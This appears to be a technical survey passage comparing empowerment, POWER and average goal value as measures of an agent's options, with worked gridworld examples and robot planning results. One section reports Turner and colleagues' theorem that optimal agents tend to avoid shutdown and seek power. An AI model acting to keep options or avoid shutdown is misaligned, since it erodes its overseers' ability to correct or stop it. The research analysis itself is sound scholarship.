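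In some worlds, every state has the same potential empowerment. Capdepuy gives the example of an agent on a line that always knows its position and can jump to any of $N$ positions in one step, so its potential empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits everywhere. In this world, a perfect goal-reacher with equally likely goals maximizes empowerment in every sense, and training it to seek potential empowerment as well would add nothing. The two objectives differ only when some states are harder to leave, or offer fewer exits, than others.

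| Method | What the agent does for each code | How often each code comes up | Where the agent goes before it gets a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary goal training | optimized | fixed by the designer | not optimized |
| *Hierarchical Empowerment* | optimized | optimized | not optimized |
| *Scaling Empowered Agents* | optimized | fixed, but the codes are continuous and have no preset meaning | optimized by a second policy |

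The last method needs a second policy to take the agent to states with high empowerment, because a set of skills can measure how empowered a state is but doesn't take the agent there. The skills then use the empowerment that the second policy has gained.

### Potential empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues prove a theorem that gives potential empowerment a geometric meaning. Let $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ be the set of all occupancies that some policy can produce from $s_0$. Then

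$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Suppose a forecaster has to choose one distribution $q$ for where the agent will be, without knowing which policy it will follow. The KL divergence measures how far off the forecast is for a policy with occupancy $p$. The forecaster picks the $q$ with the smallest worst-case error. According to the theorem, that error equals the potential empowerment of the state. The error is small if the agent can do very little, since one forecast is then close for every policy. It grows when the agent can do many different things, because any one forecast will be badly wrong about some of them.

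The best forecast $q^*$ is like the centre of the smallest ball that contains every reachable occupancy, and the potential empowerment is the radius of the ball. (The picture is a loose one, because the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ generally differs from the one from $q$ to $p$.)

Half of the proof is short. Suppose a set of skills has the occupancies $p_z$, and let $\bar p$ be their average. For any forecast $q$,

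$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_z \,\|\, q)\right] = I(Z;S_+) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most the average error of the forecast, which is at most its worst error. Therefore, no set of skills can transmit more information than the radius. A standard theorem about channel capacity shows that the best skills transmit this much. The same equation then shows that their average occupancy is the centre $q^*$ and that every skill in use lies on the edge of the ball.

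At the hub, the reachable occupancies are the four rooms and all mixtures of them, which form a tetrahedron with one room at each corner. The centre gives each room a probability of 1/4, and each corner is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits away from it. In a room, only one occupancy is possible, so the radius is zero. From the start, the occupancies for going straight to $g_1$ and for going through the hub to $g_3$ are both 1.95 bits from the centre. The occupancy for going through the hub to $g_1$ is only 1.72 bits from the centre, and the best set of skills leaves it out.

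Ji and colleagues also prove that the best skills are always at corners of the set, so none of them is a mixture of other behaviors. Goal training finds corners too, because the discounted time an agent spends at its goal is a linear function of its occupancy, and a linear function over a set of this shape always has a maximum at a corner. But goal training doesn't adjust how often each corner is chosen or take the agent to a state where the corners are further apart.

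### The key and the grid

Ji and colleagues computed what an agent does if it seeks the largest radius. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid with walls, and a key lies at the top of the hallway. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it can pick up or drop the key at the key's square. The agent needs the key to enter some parts of the grid.

To find the potential empowerment of a state, they needed the corners of its set of occupancies. There can be far too many to list, since even a plain grid of this size with five actions can have up to $5^{25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$. They therefore drew 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state and solved for the occupancy that maximizes each one, which is always a corner. They then used a standard algorithm for channel capacity to find the best distribution over these corners. Because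 the search can miss corners, the resulting estimate may be too low but not too high. They then trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the estimated potential empowerment as its reward.

The agent walked up the hallway, picked up the key and went to the middle of the grid. In a similar grid without a key or walls, it went straight to the middle. Holding the key is part of the state, so being in the middle with the key is a different state from being there without it, and the agent can reach much more with the key. How central a state is therefore depends on what the agent can do from it as well as on its location.

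The experiment used a single small grid without noise, and the researchers gave the algorithm the exact rules of the environment. The result is good evidence about what the objective favors, but weak evidence about how easily an agent could learn such behavior in a larger world. The agent fetched the key because its reward was potential empowerment. An agent trained to reach squares on the same grid would have a reason to fetch the key if its goal was in a closed part, but if its goal was an open square in the hallway, the detour would only delay it.

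## Do states with more empowerment serve more goals?

Picking up the key let the agent reach more states. Whether that helps with a later goal depends on which of those states turn out to be goals, which empowerment does not measure. To check this on the rooms map, suppose that the four rooms are equally likely to be the goal and that arriving after $k$ steps is worth $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent already at its goal gets 1. (Earlier examples did not discount the first step, but this doesn't change how the routes compare.)

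From the hub, every room is one step away, so the average goal value is 0.9. From the start, two rooms are one step away and two are two steps away, so the average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81)/4 = 0.855. An agent in a room has reached one goal and can never reach the other three, so its average is 0.25. The hub has the highest average, followed by the start and then the rooms, which is the same order as for potential empowerment.

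Whether empowerment and average goal value agree depends on the goal prior. If a fraction $p$ of the goals are in $g_1$, standing in $g_1$ has an average goal value of $p$, while the hub's is still 0.9. When $p > 0.9$, $g_1$ is therefore the best place to wait for a goal, even though it has no empowerment.

There is some evidence that empowerment tracks closeness to goals on larger maps. Salge and colleagues report that in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, those with high five-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all the others. This is a little surprising, because five-step empowerment depends only on what is nearby. A similar correlation appeared in a later experiment in a grid with a box to push, but it broke down where the box was too far away for the agent to reach within its horizon. If the horizon is long enough, empowerment no longer distinguishes between squares.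 With 100 steps, the agent can get from any square of the maze to any other, so every square has $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, although some are still much closer to most goals.

### Averaging over reward functions

Average goal value covers only goals of the form "be in this place". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure for rewards of any kind. In their setting, each state has a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A reward function $R$ lists these rewards, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total that an agent can collect from $s$. POWER averages this over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

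$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state gets the same reward forever, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between staying and moving permanently to a second state, it gets the better of two draws, which is 2/3 on average.

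Now suppose the second state always sends the agent straight back. If that state has the better reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step, and has to accept the first state's reward in between. The POWER of the first state is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which is about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$. It is lower than 2/3 because the agent can visit the second state but can't stay there.

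The best of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the hub of the rooms map, with its permanent choice of four rooms, has a POWER of 4/5. All three measures rank the states of the map in the same order:

| The agent stands at | Potential empowerment | Average goal value | POWER with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| hub $h$ | 2 bits | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| start $s$ | 1.951 bits | 0.855 | 0.79 |
| any room | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.50 |

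### What holds for most reward functions

These numbers depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all the reward on one terminal state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" reward functions, in an unusual sense of the word. Shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states produces other reward functions. A comparison such as "right is better than left" holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour right as favour left.

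Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path ends in room $a$, and the right path leads to a choice between rooms $b$ and $c$. The agent can't turn back, and only its long-run average reward matters. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of $a$ and $b$ gives one that makes right better. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so among the ways to assign three given rewards to the rooms, those that favor left never outnumber those that favor right. If the three rewards are all different, right is better in four of the six assignments.

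The general theorem applies the same argument to patterns of long-run behavior, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. Suppose two sets of patterns don't overlap, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states renamed. Then optimal agents end up in the larger set for most reward functions. In many environments, shutting an agent down puts it in a single terminal state, while many other permanent outcomes remain possible if it keeps running. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents in such environments tend to avoid shutdown. With discounted rewards, the argument also requires the matching outcomes to arrive at the same times.

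The theorem connects to goal training because shuffling the rewards of a goal that rewards only one state turns it into a goal for another state. Counting shuffled versions therefore amounts to a uniform prior over goals. Under that prior, the theorem mainly reflects that there are more goals where there are more outcomes. The agent also knows its reward function from the start. It takes the right path because the best room is there, and it would give up no reward to keep the other room available. The theorem therefore describes which states an agent passes through on the way to most of its goals, and doesn't show that the agent wants options for their own sake.

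An action can also lead to more POWER and yet be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues give an example with two actions and uniform rewards. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. From the northern state, the agent can reach every long-run outcome available from the other state, plus one more. But that extra outcome is best for only a third of reward functions, and for the rest, going north is a detour. The hub is similar for an agent at the start. It has the highest average goal value on the map, but going there adds a step if the goal is $g_1$ or $g_2$.

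The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments with the required symmetries. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory to many decision procedures that aren't optimal. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney hold that these theorems' conclusions depend mainly on the assumed prior over rewards.

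### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

An agent in one of the rooms has no influence over anything, so its empowerment is 0. Its POWER is still 0.5, because POWER includes rewards the agent would get anyway. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* objects that POWER therefore mixes control with luck, since a state that gives high reward whatever the agent does has high POWER. Empowerment avoids this problem and needs no prior over rewards, but it can't measure how much people could still attain by their own standards.

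Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment, and they give cases in which $n$-step empowerment has strange results. For example, it can depend on whether $n$ is even. Suppose a hallway has three rooms, and an agent that enters a room has to return to the hallway on the next step. Starting from the hallway, the agent can be in any of the three rooms after an odd number of steps, so the hallway's empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number, the agent is always back in the hallway, so the empowerment is 0 bits. The value keeps alternating however large $n$ gets. The discounted definition avoids this because the agent may be stopped after an odd or an even number of steps, and it gives about 0.83 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$.

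Their other objection also applies to the discounted definition. Suppose a traveller can stop for lunch in one of two towns and then go on to one of two cities. On one map the choice of town determines the city, and on another the traveller can choose the city separately. Both maps have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, because empowerment depends only on where the traveller can be at a single moment, and there are always two such places. But a traveller who wants the first town and the second city may get both only on the map with separate choices, and POWER is higher there.

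Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring information about whole trajectories might solve the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment this way. Under their definition, the map with separate choices has 2 bits of empowerment and the other map has 1.

A weakness of both POWER and empowerment is that they assume the agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an enormous number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one particular action. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can expect only 1/2 on the right and is better off on the left, where it can still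 expect 2/3. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent actually has.

### From bits to success rates

In one simple setting, high empowerment guarantees success at goals. Suppose the agent takes a single action, there are $N$ possible outcomes, and every outcome is an equally likely goal. For each goal the agent takes the action most likely to produce it, which succeeds with probability $\max_a P(s \mid a)$. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, prove a family of inequalities for this setting, and the simplest of them is

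$$2^{\mathfrak{E}} \le \sum_s \max_a P(s \mid a)$$

The sum is $N$ times the average success rate, so the agent succeeds on average at least $2^{\mathfrak{E}}/N$ of the time. At the hub this bound is 4/4, so the agent succeeds every time. With the faulty doors, which send the agent into a random room, empowerment is zero and the bound drops to 1/4, the success rate expected by chance.

The proof uses the forecaster from the radius theorem. Suppose it gives each outcome a probability proportional to the best success rate for that outcome. Then no action can produce an outcome with probability greater than $\sum_s \max_a P(s \mid a)$ times its forecast probability, so the forecast error is at most the logarithm of this sum for every action. Empowerment is the smallest worst-case error that any forecast can have, so it is also at most this logarithm.

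The guarantee fails when most outcomes aren't goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches, and the person can flip one or none at each step. That makes 8 choices per step and 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any of their four goals. The second interface lets the person reach any of the four goals but provides only $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would provide the switches.

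Their random environments contained no such useless outcomes. Even so, only 58% of the environments had the most empowerment in the same state where the person's behavior transmits the most information about the goal. The state with the most transmitted information also had the best guarantee of attainment in 42%. But most of the misses were small. On average, the state with the best guarantee was at the 96th percentile for transmitted information, and the state with the most transmitted information was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. The rank correlation between empowerment and transmitted information fell as environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

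### A guarantee for random rewards

Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee that also covers longer horizons and rewards spread over many states. Their agent has a set of skills for its starting state $s_0$. It then learns a random reward function and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Let $J(s_0)$ be the expected reward of that skill, averaged over reward functions. Each state's reward is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance, so the prior favours no state over another (it is isotropic). Then

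$$J(s_0) \ge \frac{1}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, p, s_0)$$

where the effective empowerment of the skills is in nats and $c$ is a constant of about 0.8. The agent can therefore expect a reward of at least about half the number of nats that its skills transmit. $J$ resembles POWER, since both average the best achievable return over random reward functions. But the rewards here have mean zero, so an agent without any choice scores 0, and luck no longer counts.

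The proof first considers an agent that knows the reward function and chooses between using one particular skill $z$ and picking a skill at random. Both options have an expected reward of zero before the rewards are drawn, so the average gain from choosing the better one is half the average size of the difference between their rewards. This difference is larger when the occupancy of skill $z$ is further from the average occupancy of all the skills. The agent actually has more than these two options, so $J$ is at least as large as this gain.

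The other half of the proof shows that skills can't transmit much information unless their occupancies are far from the average. So if a state has many bits of empowerment, the skills available from it must differ, and being able to choose among them gives an agent more reward on average when rewards are random.

If only the four rooms count as states, the true value of $J$ for the hub is 2.06 and the bound is 0.69. With 100 rooms, the true value is about 25 and the bound is 2.3. Ji and colleagues likewise find that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a small number of distinguishable outcomes.

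### More information but less reward

A lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee that the state with more empowerment has the higher $J$. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty and a state from which it can aim at any of three. In the second state, it hits its target with probability 23/30 and lands on each of the other two outcomes with probability 7/60. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57) but a lower $J$ (0.80 versus 0.95).

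The comparison is uneven because it sets the variance of the rewards equal to the number of outcomes, so the rewards vary more in the three-outcome case. With equal variance, the reliable state would have a slightly higher $J$, at 0.564 standard deviations against 0.550. But the conclusion holds even with equal variance if the example is changed slightly. If the agent in the unreliable state hits its target 80% of the time and each of the other two outcomes 10% of the time, that state has a $J$ of 0.592 standard deviations. It is then better for random rewards than the reliable state, although its empowerment is a third lower, at 0.66 bits.

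This can happen because errors affect information and expected reward differently. Missing 20% of the time reduces the information from 1.58 bits to 0.66, a loss of more than half. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the same errors shrink the differences between the skills' rewards by only 30%. Being able to reach the third outcome adds more expected reward than these errors remove.

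In continuous worlds the gap can be far larger. Suppose an agent has 1,024 skills, each of which takes it in one step to a different point within a millimetre of some location, where it stays. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the present state included, as in Ji and colleagues' definition, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, no two skills can differ in expected reward by more than 0.0018. Adding more such skills increases empowerment without limit but doesn't raise this maximum difference in reward. Information depends only on whether an observer can tell outcomes apart, so the distance between them doesn't affect it.

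The theorem for discrete worlds avoids this problem only because it assumes that every state has an independent reward, so two neighbouring points can have completely different values. Under a smooth reward function, neighbouring points have almost the same value. Sensor noise would keep the number of bits finite in a real robot, but the robot could still have many distinguishable outcomes that nobody has any reason to choose between.

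Discrete worlds have the same difficulty when the reward prior is uneven. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, Ji and colleagues' bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction in which rewards vary least, and this can be zero. Suppose every reward function gives all four rooms the same random reward. The agent at the hub still has 2 bits of empowerment, but it gains nothing from choosing one room over another. Ji and colleagues prove that such a prior exists for any number of skills, because rewards can always vary in a way that makes no difference between the skills. The dial with sixteen settings is an everyday example, since no goal involves it.

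### What is left of Salge's hypothesis

Salge and his coauthors proposed that a drive towards empowerment helps with a range of goals, but they didn't specify how the goals are distributed, which largely determines the outcome in the results above. If goals or rewards are spread evenly over everything the agent can distinguish, high empowerment guarantees some benefit, although a state with less empowerment may offer more. If they are concentrated on a few features of the world, high empowerment doesn't guarantee any benefit. Ji and colleagues call their theorem a partial answer to the hypothesis and conclude that the hypothesis isn't true in general for current definitions of empowerment.

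A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these failures are constructed, and that the things an agent can control are usually things somebody cares about. That may often be true, but empowerment doesn't measure how often. Designers can improve the match through their choice of sensors. Salge and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an agent meant to care about its location could compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone. This agent would ignore the dial, but only because its designer already knew the dial was irrelevant.

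## When does an agent have reason to keep its options open?

Average goal value describes how useful a state is to an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. An agent that already knows its goal is $g_1$, as in ordinary goal training, gains nothing from being able to reach $g_4$. Whether an agent has reason to go to a state with many options therefore depends largely on when it learns its goal.

### A goal that arrives late

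On the rooms map, with four equally likely goals and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, an agent that sees its goal at the start can plan separately for each goal. It goes through the hub only for $g_3$ and $g_4$, and its average value is 0.855.

Now suppose the agent sees the goal only after its first step, so it has to choose the same first step for all four goals. If it goes to the hub, it can enter the right room on the next step, so it always gets 0.81. If it enters $g_1$ at once, it is right a quarter of the time and gets 0.9/4 = 0.225 on average. The hub is now the best first step, even though it was a detour for $g_1$ and $g_2$ when the agent knew the goal from the start.

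Let $Q(s,a,g)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for the goal $g$. The two cases differ only in the order of averaging and choosing:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\max_a Q(s,a,g)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a\, \mathbb{E}_g\left[Q(s,a,g)\right]$$

The left side is 0.855 and the right side is 0.81, so the agent would gain 0.045 by learning its goal one step earlier. The left side can never be smaller than the right, because an agent that knows its goal could always ignore that knowledge. Ordinary goal training maximizes the left side, where the agent never has to choose a step that suits several goals at once.

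To train an agent for the right side, designers could give the policy a blank in place of the goal until the goal arrives. The best value the agent can get while it sees the blank is

$$V(s, \text{blank}) = \gamma \max_{s'} \bar V(s')$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states it can move to and $\bar V$ is the average goal value. The hub has an average goal value of 0.9 and a room has 0.25, which gives 0.81 and 0.225 as before. So until its goal arrives, an optimal agent moves towards average goal value. Unlike the second policy in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, which moves towards empowerment, it would ignore the dial with sixteen settings.

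The options also have to last until the goal appears. If the goal appeared only after the second step, the agent would already have left the hub, because it can't wait there. Going through the hub would then be worth 0.81/4 = 0.2025, which is less than guessing straight away.

| The goal appears | Best first step | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| before the first step | a direct door for $g_1$ and $g_2$, the hub for $g_3$ and $g_4$ | 0.855 |
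| after the first step | the hub | 0.81 |
| after the second step | $g_1$ or $g_2$, as a guess | 0.225 |

### Menus and future tastes

Economists described this structure long before anyone trained goal-conditioned agents. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. Someone who is certain to want fish doesn't care whether the menu also has pasta. But a person may prefer a menu with both dishes to either dish alone, which would make no sense if they already knew what they were going to order. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu $A$ is then

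$$V(A) = \sum_t \max_{x \in A} u(x,t)$$

where $t$ ranges over possible tastes and $u(x,t)$ says how good item $x$ is for a person with taste $t$, weighted by how much that taste matters. The theorem needs two main conditions. Adding items never makes a menu worse, and if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either.

If we replace tastes with goals and menus with sets of reachable rooms, this becomes average goal value without the discounting. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the idea to repeated decisions, where each choice affects what the person can choose later. Its formulas are Bellman equations, the kind of recursive equation that reinforcement learning uses to compute values.

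The words "as if" in Kreps's result matter because an agent's choices between menus may not show whether it wants options for their own sake. Suppose one agent simply likes options and ranks menus by their number of items, $k$. A second agent cares only about reaching its goal, which will be one of $N$ equally likely outcomes, so it ranks menus by $k/N$, the chance that its goal is on the menu. These rankings are identical, so no choice between menus can tell the two agents apart. In a deterministic world, an agent that maximizes empowerment also ranks menus this way, since $\log_2 k$ increases with $k$.

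We could distinguish the two agents only by telling them their goals before they choose. The second agent would then stop giving something up for a longer menu, while the first would continue, like an agent on the rooms map that steps to the hub even though its goal is $g_1$.

### Hints and the cost of waiting

Agents often have only partial information about their goal. Suppose the agent gets a hint at the start that names the right room with probability $q$, then sees the actual goal after its first step. If the hint is $g_1$, entering that room at once is worth $0.9q$, while going to the hub is still worth 0.81. The agent should therefore act on the hint only if $q$ is above 0.9, and a hint that is right 85% of the time wouldn't change its first step.

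Suppose instead that the hint comes after the first step and the agent never sees the actual goal. Going to the hub and following the hint is worth $0.81q$, and guessing at the start is worth 0.225, so the hub is better if $q$ is above 0.278. A random hint would be right 25% of the time. When waiting reduces the reward by only a tenth, then, a hint needs to be only slightly better than chance to be worth waiting for.

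Both thresholds depend on the discount factor. The agent acts on an early hint if $q > \gamma$, and it waits for a late one if $q > 1/(4\gamma)$. A less patient agent, with a lower $\gamma$, therefore commits on weaker evidence and needs better information to make waiting worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0.5$, both thresholds are 0.5.

*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies this trade-off for an agent that moves towards one of two rewards and can learn the value of one of them only through a series of noisy observations. Delaying the choice is often optimal, particularly when it is hard to tell at first which reward is better and waiting has little downside. If the quality of the observations depends on the agent's position, it can be optimal to approach the uncertain reward to observe it better, even when that reward currently seems somewhat worse.

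An agent that knows its goal may also have reason to wait if it is uncertain about the world. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) give the example of two doors that lead to the same goal, one of which is locked at random. Reaching the goal takes 10 blocks of five actions if the agent tries the open door first and 18 blocks if it tries the locked one first, so guessing takes 14 on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 blocks, so an agent that checks first takes 12.

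A planner that commits to one fixed sequence of actions counts only the drawbacks of the detour. Chowdhury and colleagues let plans branch on what the agent will observe. Branching raised the success rate from 59% to 87% on a simulated version of the task when the planner had a perfect simulator. On four other tasks, it added only 1 to 4 percentage points because no observation came in time to change the plan. For example, the agent might fall through ice without warning.

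The options that matter in the door example are different routes to a single goal. In a world like this, an agent could learn from ordinary goal training to keep both routes open, but it would still have no reason to care whether it could reach other goals.

### A second goal

An agent with a known goal has a reason to care about other goals if one of them might come next. The rooms map can't show this, because the agent can never leave a room. Suppose instead that its goal is a room with two entrances. Using the first takes one step, but the door locks permanently behind the agent. Using the second takes two steps and leaves the exit open. When the agent arrives, there is a probability $p$ that a second goal appears two steps away through the open exit.

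The short entrance is worth $\gamma$, since the agent can never reach a second goal. The long one is worth $\gamma^2$ for the first goal plus $p\gamma^4$ for the possible second one. The long entrance is better when

$$\gamma^2 + p\gamma^4 > \gamma, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^3}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.1/0.729, or about 0.14. If there is more than a 14% chance of another goal, an agent that earns reward only for reaching goals should give up a tenth of its reward for the present goal to keep the exit open.

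The threshold is very sensitive to the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% chance of a second goal is enough. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.68, the threshold is above 1, so the agent should take the short entrance even if a second goal is certain. The number of later goals matters less. If every goal has the same chance $p$ of being followed by another, with the same distances, the threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$ falls only to 0.12, because long series of goals are rare when $p$ is this small.

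The calculation assumes that the agent starts on the second goal from where it finished the first. In the usual training setting, which Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025) describe in *A tale of two goals*, the agent starts on each goal from a newly drawn state, so its choice of entrance doesn't affect how easily it can reach the next goal. With each attempt scored separately, the short entrance is then better for every value of $p$.

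The incentive also disappears if the learning algorithm treats reaching the goal as the end of the episode, even though the world continues. Nothing that happens afterwards then counts, even if the agent has just locked itself in. So an agent has this incentive only if its training includes later goals. Using it for a series of goals after training doesn't change what it learned.

### What happens with successive goals in practice

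Serris and colleagues tested agents under this kind of mismatch. In many systems for long tasks, a planner breaks a route into intermediate goals and gives them one at a time to a policy that learned to reach single goals. In one of their environments, Dubins Hallway, the agent steers a car that moves at constant speed through a maze. If the car hits a wall, it is stuck for the rest of the episode. The goals specify only a position, so the car can arrive pointing in any direction.

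An agent that knew only its next goal levelled off at a 20% success rate on the five test goals. In a typical run, its value estimate rose as it approached an intermediate goal, then dropped to almost zero when it arrived, because by then it was too late to turn. Two other agents, which also received a later goal and earned reward for both, learned to reach all five test goals. In a pole-balancing task, where arriving at one goal doesn't prevent the agent from reaching the next, all the agents usually succeeded. The agent that knew only its next goal was slower because it braked before each intermediate goal.

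These experiments show that agents trained on single goals can end up in states from which they can't continue, and that rewarding the next goal as well corrects this. But the later goal was known, so the agents learned to prepare for that goal and could have given up every other option without losing any reward.

Few experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, require a goal-conditioned agent to learn what to do before its goal arrives or while its next goal is unknown, so the result for late goals on the rooms map is mainly a prediction about trained agents. One way to test it would be to train some agents with the goal visible from the start and others with a delay, then show all of them the goal at the start. Optimal agents from both groups would go straight to $g_1$, but a neural network trained with the delay might still go through the hub, as it learned to do in training.

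### Robots that prepare for unknown tasks

Researchers in robot planning have studied unknown next tasks more directly. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that gets one task at a time in a home that nobody resets. The quickest way to clear the dining table might be to put a plate on the desk, but the plate is then in the way when somebody needs the desk. The robot doesn't know its next task, but it can use a probability distribution $P(\tau)$ over tasks. Among the states $s'$ that complete its present task, it looks for the one that minimizes

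$$C(s_0 \to s') + \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, C_\tau(s')$$

The first term is the cost of getting to $s'$ from the present state $s_0$, and $C_\tau(s')$ is the cost of doing task $\tau$ from there. This is the second-goal calculation in terms of costs. The robot looks only one task ahead, and that task is certain to come but unknown. Solving every possible task from every candidate state would take too long, so a neural network trained in advance estimates the sum.

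They tested this in simulated worlds of blocks and coloured regions, with 20 to 25 equally likely tasks in each. The baseline was a myopic planner, which minimizes the cost of the current task and ignores later ones. Over 100 sequences of 10 tasks in each of 32 worlds, looking ahead reduced the average cost per task by 5%, or by 11% if the robot could also rearrange the blocks before its first task. The objective doesn't include the cost of this rearranging, so the 11% figure applies to a robot with free time and isn't a net reduction.

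Later work moved to larger settings. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) added continuous positions, such as exactly where a mug stands in a cabinet. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) simulated 500 homes and 500 restaurants. The table gives the average cost per task, which is comparable only within a row.

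| Work | Setting | Myopic | Looking ahead | Preparing, then looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues, 2023 | blocks and regions | 827.8 | 785.1 | 735.9 |
| Dhakal and colleagues, 2024 | reaching objects among movable obstacles | 56.1 | 37.8 | 9.5 |
| Dhakal and colleagues, 2024 | loading and unloading a cabinet | 283.2 | 235.8 | 219.9 |
| Talukder and colleagues, 2024 | homes | 260.1 | 246.1 | 154.5 |
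| Talukder and colleagues, 2024 | restaurants | 1139.1 | 780.6 | 654.7 |

The benefit of looking ahead depends on how much one task can interfere with another. In the homes, every task was to put an object somewhere, and the saving was about 5%. The restaurant tasks also included washing, filling and serving, so the state in which the robot left a cup or a knife mattered more, and the saving was 31.5%.

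In the setting with movable obstacles, preparation put the objects in a rough ring, where the robot could reach each one without moving another. Looking ahead then had no further benefit, and the myopic planner did as well as the one that looked ahead (9.5 for both). Looking ahead also doesn't help Capdepuy's agent on a line, because it can jump to any position in one step.

The next task may also belong to another agent. In *Courteous Anticipation*, Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026) simulated a restaurant with a robot cook, a server and a cleaner, each with abilities that the others lacked. Tasks took an average of 299 seconds when each robot planned for everyone's possible next task, compared with 321 when each considered only its own and 377 when none looked ahead. For instance, the cleaner washed a dirty bowl that it could have left on the counter, because the cook and the server couldn't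 wash it.

These robots all prepare because their designers included the cost of future tasks in the objective and gave the system a task distribution to learn from. (Some designers add a similar future-task term to a learning agent's reward to discourage side effects.) The myopic planner is the closest counterpart to ordinary goal training, and it regularly left things where they got in the way of its later tasks. The results are good evidence that preparing for unknown tasks helps when changes made during one task carry over to the next, but they don't show that an agent would learn to prepare without such an objective.

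### An agent that is unsure of its reward

An agent can also be uncertain about its goal because it has conflicting evidence about what people want. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. An assistant that learns from both her words and her behavior gets two incompatible reward functions. It can't postpone all work until it resolves the conflict, so it should do what is useful now and avoid ruling out what she may turn out to want.

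Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure the options that an action $a$ destroys by comparing it with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\right]$$

The penalty is an average over the reward functions $r$ that the agent considers possible, and it counts only losses. Earlier methods subtracted a penalty of this kind from the reward, which discourages any plan that will eventually have a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract it only when the agent picks its next action. The agent can then begin such a plan and stop just before the step that would destroy options.

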